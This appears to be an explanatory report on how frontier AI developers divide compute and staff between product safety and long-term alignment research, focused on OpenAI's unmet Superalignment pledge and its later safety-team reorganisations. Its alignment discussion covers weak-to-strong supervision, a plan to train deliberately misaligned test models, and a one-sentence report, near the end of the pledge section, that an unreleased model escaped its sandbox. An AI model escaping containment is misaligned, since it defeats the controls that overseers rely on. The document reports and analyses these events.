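# How frontier AI developers divide resources between product safety and long-term alignment research

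## What counts as product safety and what counts as alignment research?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They all employ safety staff, but those staff do very different jobs. Product safety teams work to keep current chatbots from insulting customers, helping fraudsters or mishandling users in distress. Long-term alignment researchers study how to keep control of systems that nobody has built yet. Both groups draw on the same payroll and chips. The split between them became a public dispute after OpenAI failed to meet a 2023 pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team, which did long-term alignment research.

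### The categories

Product safety is work that reduces harm from models that are on sale or soon will be. It includes trust and safety (writing usage rules, detecting abuse, handling harm to users) and the training that makes a chatbot behave acceptably. It also includes safeguards, the filters and classifiers that run alongside a deployed model to block or flag misuse. A typical project is a self-harm classifier, a small model that reads a conversation as it happens, estimates whether the user is at risk and, if so, triggers a more careful reply or a helpline number. If a developer neglects this work, users and their families notice first, then journalists, and eventually perhaps courts and regulators.

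Catastrophic-risk evaluation means testing whether a model could enable or cause mass harm, usually before release. In a bioweapons evaluation, testers measure how far a model helps someone through the steps towards a biological weapon, and the developer compares the result with a threshold. Customers would not notice if a developer skipped this test, and only the few people who read developers' risk reports closely are in a position to. The thresholds can also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model used to cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could give malicious actors significant help. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it can substitute for human experts who are hard to find. Anthropic reported that its models may give malicious actors significant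 help but do not meet the new threshold.

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), emphasizes systems' aims more than their capabilities. Plenty of this work concerns current models. Long-term alignment research is the part aimed at systems more capable than today's, and its results may not improve any current product. One of its central problems is how people can train a system whose work they can no longer check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), describes trials in which a much weaker language model grades a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans grading a superhuman system. If a developer drops a project like that, hardly anyone besides its own researchers notices, and any harm would appear only with a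 later model.

Capability research, by contrast, mainly makes models more capable. Delaney and colleagues concede in a footnote that no clear boundary separates it from safety research. The best-known overlap is the technique that helped turn language models into chatbots.

### How an alignment technique became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a score that a programmer wrote. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks and gave misalignment as a motive. For example, it is hard to write a formula for how well a table has been cleaned, and a robot that maximises a rough approximation may score well without doing what its owner wants. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two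 long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the system learned to behave in ways that the reward model predicted people would prefer. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The reward model gives each clip (or, later, each written answer) a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is $e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})$. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

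Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. A model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, continues whatever text it receives and does not follow instructions, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. OpenAI's Alignment team set out to change that in three steps:

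1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 trained on them.
2. The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The language model practised on further prompts while an algorithm nudged it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The result, InstructGPT, was a much better product. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The two training runs for the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their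 customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

They also warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", the performance that a model loses through alignment training. RLHF had a low tax and a large co-benefit, which is the gain in a product's usefulness from safety research.

InstructGPT's contribution to the long-term problem is harder to judge. The model usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm, and when prompted to be maximally biased, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, though they considered RLHF a building block in several proposals for handling them.

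When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said that it had trained the model with RLHF, using InstructGPT's methods and a slightly different way of collecting data. It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Paul Christiano defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a commenter there replied that ChatGPT had been worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, most of it thanks to RLHF. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He thought ChatGPT took off because it let anyone talk to a model whose abilities the public had underrated, and that ordinary training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well. The dispute depends mainly on that last claim, and the commenter later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test of it. Bing misbehaved so badly as to be "economically unviable",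 and the commenter believed Microsoft had released it without RLHF, but that was a guess about how Microsoft trained it. Even if RLHF deserves less credit, as Christiano argues, OpenAI still built its breakthrough product with a tool from its alignment researchers.

Safety and capability work now share a stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a reinforcement learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. There is no good way to classify spending on that stage as either safety or capability research.

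### Five projects under three tests

One can sort a project by its purpose, its time horizon (when the work should produce results) or its visibility (whether users would notice if it were missing). The table sorts five projects in each of these ways.

| Project | Purpose | Time horizon | Visibility to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm classifier | Product safety | Product safety | Product safety |
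| Bioweapons evaluation | Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Looks like product safety: it concerns the next release | Looks like long-term research: users see nothing |
| Sycophancy reduction | Product safety or alignment research, depending on the motive | Product safety | Product safety |
| Interpretability | Alignment research | Long-term, unless the tool goes into use now | Looks like long-term research |
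| Supervising systems smarter than their supervisors | Long-term alignment research | Long-term alignment research | Long-term alignment research |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Ji and colleagues list it, along with untruthful answers and deception, among behaviours that get worse as models grow. A developer may want to reduce it simply because flattery makes for a poor assistant. It may also worry that a model trained to please its raters will later mislead them about something that matters. The training could be identical in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the training cannot tell why the developer funded it.

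Interpretability research tries to translate a model's internal computations into concepts that people can understand. Using it to detect a hidden goal would serve alignment, and customers don't see this work. But if the developer turns a finding into a detector that runs alongside a deployed model, the finding becomes a product safeguard.

The bioweapons evaluation changes category most often, which is a good reason to give such tests a category of their own. A developer could double its spending on them without doing any work on how to supervise smarter systems. If both were counted as "catastrophic risk", that increase would be recorded as a shift towards long-term research.

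Research on supervising systems smarter than their supervisors still counts as alignment research under all three tests, for now. RLHF also began as research, on behaviour that people could recognise but not specify, and it reached a mass-market product in about five years. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, was at too early a stage to help deployed models. But as models take on work that human raters cannot check, customers could start paying for a reliable way to check it.

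Proposals to regulate computing power face the same problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power developers use to improve capabilities, so they have to define which work the limit covers. Westover and Sheffield consider a perfect classification infeasible and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. Dean and Larsen include any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, OpenAI's 2022 alignment project would almost certainly count as capability research. Dean and Larsen also list safeguard classifiers separately from research that has little effect on capabilities, so one large part of product safety is not counted as research.

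### What there is to divide

A developer divides at least five resources: compute, staff, money, its leaders' attention, and release time, which is how long it will hold back a finished model for more work. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run models, usually counted in chip-hours. R&D compute is the part used for research and training rather than for serving customers. A compute share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to one kind of work. The total matters because 6% of R&D compute is less than 6% of all compute.

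Compute causes the most friction because developers cannot buy as much as they want. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its publications, puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each and notes that demand still exceeds supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Even at that scale, serving customers, training the next model and running safety experiments compete for the same chips. Safety work can also take time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training as well as accepting the overhead.

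The other resources, staff and leaders' attention, are harder to measure. Someone who can train a reward model can work on product safety, long-term alignment or capabilities, so a transfer between teams may change how resources are divided without changing the headcount. Leaders' attention often determines who wins disputes over chips or release dates, and there is little public record of it.

### Why the public evidence is partial

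Compute figures look the most solid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company allocates compute, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* puts safety work at about 6% of R&D compute. That figure is Anthropic's own estimate and covers only that company from 13 to 20 July 2026. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team of fifty people studying supervision, for example, may use fewer chips than one routine training run.

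Counts of published papers leave out research that developers don't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for withholding it: a rival could profit from research that makes models both safer and more capable, an attacker could learn how to get round a defence, and researchers may prefer to spend their time on something other than writing papers.

Changes to teams can be easy to notice but hard to interpret, because a company can move people to new managers without changing their work, or keep a team's name after most of its work has moved elsewhere. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

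Developers also describe their own safety work, but in categories that suit their needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups this work by stage, from research through internal use to public release. That is a reasonable way to manage risk, but it doesn't separate product safety from long-term research, since a single stage can include both.

Outside assessors see more evidence than the public does and cannot always share it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help other developers move faster.

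## What did OpenAI promise its Superalignment team, and what did it deliver?

Most public evidence on safety spending describes what a developer has already done. In July 2023, however, OpenAI promised a specific amount of computing power to long-term alignment research in advance. Ten months later it dissolved the Superalignment team, which was central to that promise, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received most of the computing power.

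### A team with a four-year deadline

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short announcement and recruitment notice. The company thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. It also thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would not be enough to control such a system, because people could not reliably judge it. OpenAI therefore set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, or by July 2027.

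The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. It first needed a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to grade, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It also needed to check the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in its internal computations. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. OpenAI acknowledged that it might fail, and said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it was solved.

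OpenAI kept this work separate from product safety. The new team was in addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation, so the company could not fairly count compute used for ChatGPT's filters towards the amount it had promised. However, Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

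The promise also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Leike called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool" in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked about endowing a prize but began to favour an in-house team in spring 2023. They put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. A pledge like this helps a company with hiring as soon as it is announced, but the company pays for it gradually from later budgets.

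### What "20%" could mean

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by then, and the company did not explain how it would be spread across the four years.

The team apparently didn't know what the 20% meant either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites one source who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for the calculation. As far as the team could tell, the pledge might mean 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

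The first two readings may differ because "compute" can mean machines or time on machines. Suppose OpenAI reserved a fifth of its July 2023 chips for alignment research for four years. The research would then get 20% of July 2023 capacity every year. If OpenAI instead spread a fifth of one year's chip-hours on all those machines evenly over four years, the research would get 5% a year, or a quarter as much in total.

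Under both readings, the promised share shrinks as the company grows. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 20% of July 2023 capacity comes to 20% ÷ 2.5 = 8% of total capacity in the second year and 20% ÷ 6.25 = 3.2% in the third. This growth rate is illustrative, and OpenAI's real rate may have been quite different. The table applies the same rate to four readings. In the back-loaded reading, OpenAI provides 1% of July 2023 capacity in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the fourth.

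| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount each year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount each year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount in total, back-loaded | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

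*Share of OpenAI's capacity in each year, if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.*

Many people remember the promise in the last row. When the team launched, the *South China Morning Post* described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", and Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, later called it a fifth of the company's computing power. At the assumed growth rate, that promise is more than six times as large as the first reading and about 25 times as large as the second. OpenAI's wording does not support this reading, because "to date" excludes compute the company secured afterwards.

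The word "secured" is also vague. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using in July 2023, or it could include chips it had contracted for but not yet received. The second interpretation would make the pledge larger.

It is also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. Near the top of its announcement, OpenAI mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, as parts of one effort. Further down, it promised the compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the total. This matters for whether it broke the promise, because the team lasted ten months and the pledge runs for four years.

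### What the team produced

For its main published result, the team had a small AI model supervise a large one in place of humans. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether the large model would merely copy its supervisor's mistakes or do better than the supervisor. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task, using correct answers. Then let it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong.
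2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, without showing it the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak→strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's score, $P_{\text{weak→strong}}$ is the score of the large model that learned from it, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one.

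On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier and weaker system. A large model may already be able to do the task after pretraining, so even flawed labels are enough to show it what people want. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for confident predictions, even if they contradicted the labels. That raised the recovered share to nearly 80%, or a score of about 84% in the example above. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, described the resulting performance as close to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

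The method did poorly at training reward models for ChatGPT, which is a serious weakness because RLHF depends on them. None of the team's improvements worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several improvements of its own, and only a variant of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still said the field lacked mature approaches.

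Kahn wrote that the team had got a weaker model to "control" a stronger one, which is too generous. The weak model supplied flawed labels, and the strong one learned more from them than it might have. The experiment did not involve a strong model trying to mislead its supervisor. Also, the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct answers, and nobody will have those for questions that only a superhuman system can solve. Still, this was clearly long-term alignment research of the kind OpenAI had promised, and the team published it five months after the launch.

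OpenAI also funded outside research through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no evidence. Even if OpenAI paid the full $10 million, that would be at most about 1% of the value of its compute pledge, which the *New Yorker* put at a billion dollars or more.

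### Refused requests and two resignations

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can request "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for new projects. Kahn spoke to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They told him the team's regular budget was far below the promised level and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

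OpenAI refused the Superalignment team compute that it had already promised in public, and the team was still far below the promised amount. Without that promise, the refusals would not prove much, because chips were scarce and other research teams at OpenAI presumably had requests turned down too.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the firing, did not return to work afterwards, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

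The disagreement over when the shortage began affects what the episode shows about OpenAI's priorities. If it began in November, a power struggle could explain much of it, and the team might have kept its compute had Sutskever stayed in favour. If it began in July, OpenAI was falling short of its promise while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was still leading the team. The two accounts are compatible, since a shortage that existed from the beginning could have worsened after Sutskever's fall. The earlier date better fits a *New Yorker* report that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

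Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike also resigned, but he criticised the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his 17 May post on X, which said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post from that week, also reproduces his complaint that much more of the company's "bandwidth" should go towards preparing for the next models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

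Leike's posts are the strongest evidence from a named witness. He co-led the team and would have known its budget, and he was criticising his former employer. But he gave no figures, and his claim that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute is milder than what Kahn's sources said.

The forum post had suggested that another researcher, John Schulman, would take over the team, but on the day of Leike's posts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, and said it was folding their work into its wider research organisation.

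### What OpenAI said in reply

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. Quartz, which summarised Kahn's report, did not get an immediate response either.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a reply and wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models already in development, and less on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. If he was right, Altman and Brockman were conceding part of Leike's point about priorities while defending the new ones. There are reasonable arguments for learning from real models, and the Superalignment team itself ran its experiments on existing ones. But testing each new model before release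 is mostly catastrophic-risk evaluation or product safety, and OpenAI had promised the compute for making future, more powerful models safe.

Two years later, OpenAI disputed a claim in the *New Yorker*, denying that it had reserved its better hardware for work that made money, as researchers on the team had believed. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the denial does not cover the team's share of compute. Tech Brew reports that Altman told the magazine OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which commits the company to very little.

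### How strong is the evidence?

Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told the *New Yorker* that the team received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. If so, the percentage may overstate the team's share of OpenAI's computing power, because older chips do less work per hour.

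Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced sworn evidence of how much compute the team received, but it concerned a different question. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported. That left little room for questions about the team's compute. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

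| Claim | Who made it | OpenAI's response | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount | Kahn's half-dozen unnamed sources; the *New Yorker*'s four sources gave a figure far below 20%; Leike described shortages in his own name | No comment to Kahn | Strong |
| Leaders routinely refused requests for extra chips | Kahn's unnamed sources | No comment to Kahn | Fairly strong |
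| The team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute | Four people on or close to the team, in the *New Yorker* | No rival figure | Moderate |
| Most of that was on the oldest hardware | One researcher on the team, in the *New Yorker* | Disputes the related claim that it kept better hardware for profitable work | Limited |
| Murati said that the pledge was never realistic | The *New Yorker*'s account of a conversation with Leike | None in the quoted passage | Limited |
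| The shortage began only after November 2023 | Five of Kahn's sources said that it worsened then; one said that it was there from the start | No comment to Kahn | Weak |

The two investigations are less independent than they look, because the team had only about 25 members when it closed and some of them may have spoken to both publications. The team's members also had reason to feel let down. But Kahn's sources took a risk by talking. Some feared for their jobs and others for their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements.

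OpenAI's silence is also some evidence for the central claim, because the company has the records and could disprove the claim by publishing a single figure. The team's share of compute in 2023 is unlikely to be much use to a rival now, so the common competitive reasons for keeping such figures private seem weak here.

### Did OpenAI meet any version of the pledge?

OpenAI almost certainly did not give the Superalignment team itself the compute it had promised. Under the first reading, the team should have received compute at a rate of 20% of the July 2023 amount per year. It reportedly received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's total compute, which was probably growing, so its share of the July 2023 amount would have been somewhat larger. At the assumed growth rate, OpenAI's capacity would have averaged about 1.5 times its starting level during the team's ten months. The team would therefore have received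 compute at a rate of between 1.5% and 3% of the July 2023 amount per year, which is below even the 5% reading.

OpenAI's promise fits the team's first ten months only if the company meant to deliver most of the compute towards the end of the four years. That schedule would have made some sense, since the plan was to build an automated researcher first and then use vast amounts of compute. But OpenAI dissolved the team long before the fourth year, so the team could never have received the large final instalment.

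OpenAI has a better defence if it promised the compute to work on the alignment problem across the company, rather than to the Superalignment team alone. If that work had used a steady 2% of a capacity that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have used the equivalent of 2% of the July 2023 amount in the first year, 5% in the second and 12.5% in the third, for a total of 19.5% by July 2026. Even at a steady 1%, the total would pass 20% before the deadline in July 2027. On the reading of the pledge that requires the least compute, OpenAI may already have kept its promise without anyone outside the company noticing.

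Probably no one at OpenAI understood the pledge that way in 2023, though. At the launch, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported. Murati would hardly have called the commitment unrealistic if it had required less than 1% of the company's compute over four years. If the *New Yorker*'s account of that conversation is accurate, OpenAI's leaders thought they had promised a large amount of compute and decided not to provide it.

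The fourth year of the pledge began in July 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the following month, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. This shift could in principle supply the large final instalment of a back-loaded pledge, but only if the chips went to research on aligning superintelligence rather than to monitoring or containing current models.

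## What happened to OpenAI's alignment and risk teams after May 2024?

After dissolving the Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had also closed a fourth, Preparedness, which OpenAI denies. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.)

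It is tempting to count these as four cuts to alignment research, but only Superalignment did long-term alignment research.

| Team | Main work | Known size | What OpenAI did | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Long-term alignment research | About 25 at the end | Dissolved it in May 2024 | Other research teams, though several soon left the company |
| AGI Readiness | Policy research and advice to OpenAI's leaders | Unknown | Closed it in October 2024 | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
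| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | 7 | Closed it in early 2026 | Various teams |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Unknown | Moved its head to another job in July 2026; the two sides dispute whether the team survives | Separate leads for each type of risk, under the head of safety |

### Where did the Superalignment researchers go?

Several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left within about three months of May 2024. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including Collin Burns, who led the paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on InstructGPT. John Schulman, a cofounder and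 the third leader of OpenAI's alignment research to leave since May, went to Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's figure is an informal estimate by a critic who had left OpenAI before most of the others. But he still had friends working on AGI safety there, and the company's spokesperson did not offer a different number. The larger problem is that he seems to have followed one group of people over time. His count would leave out anyone OpenAI hired or moved into safety work during those months, so it is a better guide to how much experience the company lost than to how many people still worked on safety.

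Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This is fairly good evidence that the research continued in some form, since he had no reason to flatter OpenAI. But he described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about AGI risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's staff may have done more of this research than the company published.

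### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world could cope with much more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited the teams he had led with starting the company's programme of outside testing and driving its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He did not say how many people worked for him. His economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI spread the rest of his staff around the company.

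Brundage left on much friendlier terms than Leike. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders where the gaps were. He thought no developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, but believed OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. He did not complain about budgets or chips. He thought policy research was more likely than technical safety work to benefit from moving outside a company. OpenAI's board lost a source of advice when his team closed, but the closure is weak evidence of a cut to alignment research, because the team did not do any.

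Brundage helped transfer some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, which his colleague Joshua Achiam was then building. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

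The "alignment" in the team's name referred to the company and its mission, and the team inherited projects from a policy group, so its closure should not count as a second cut to research on controlling AI systems. The name has caused confusion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called the team Superalignment's successor, which wrongly suggests that OpenAI had closed its technical alignment team twice.

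### Is there still a Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The team's first framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and he held the job for about five months.

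The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that division of responsibility is not in dispute. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article on 18 August.

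Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally reported that the team had been disbanded, but Engadget corrected the article and apologised. Engadget understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

Both sides therefore agree that Preparedness lost its dedicated head and that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI had started to spread out the work much earlier. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared it, and that the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, now handled governance, including decisions about which protections a model needed.

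The Next Web raised the concern that after July 2026 no single team had a complete view of safety. That concern is overstated if the Safety Advisory Group still works as OpenAI described it, and Jain also oversees all three areas. But OpenAI had not publicly named Jain as the responsible executive before the dispute, and its 2025 framework did not list the group's members. Outsiders have had trouble finding out who can stop a release. It is also unclear whether more or fewer people now do the testing, because neither side gave a headcount.

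### The safety leaders who left in 2026

The most senior person to leave was Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose departure became public in July. Heidecke's work had included alignment training and Preparedness's evaluations. WIRED quoted a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis.

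Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's ethics lead, had also left by August. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, had joined Anthropic by February. Vallone worked on product safety. If OpenAI had simply been moving its effort from long-term research to product safety, one might expect it to have tried hard to keep her, and perhaps it did.

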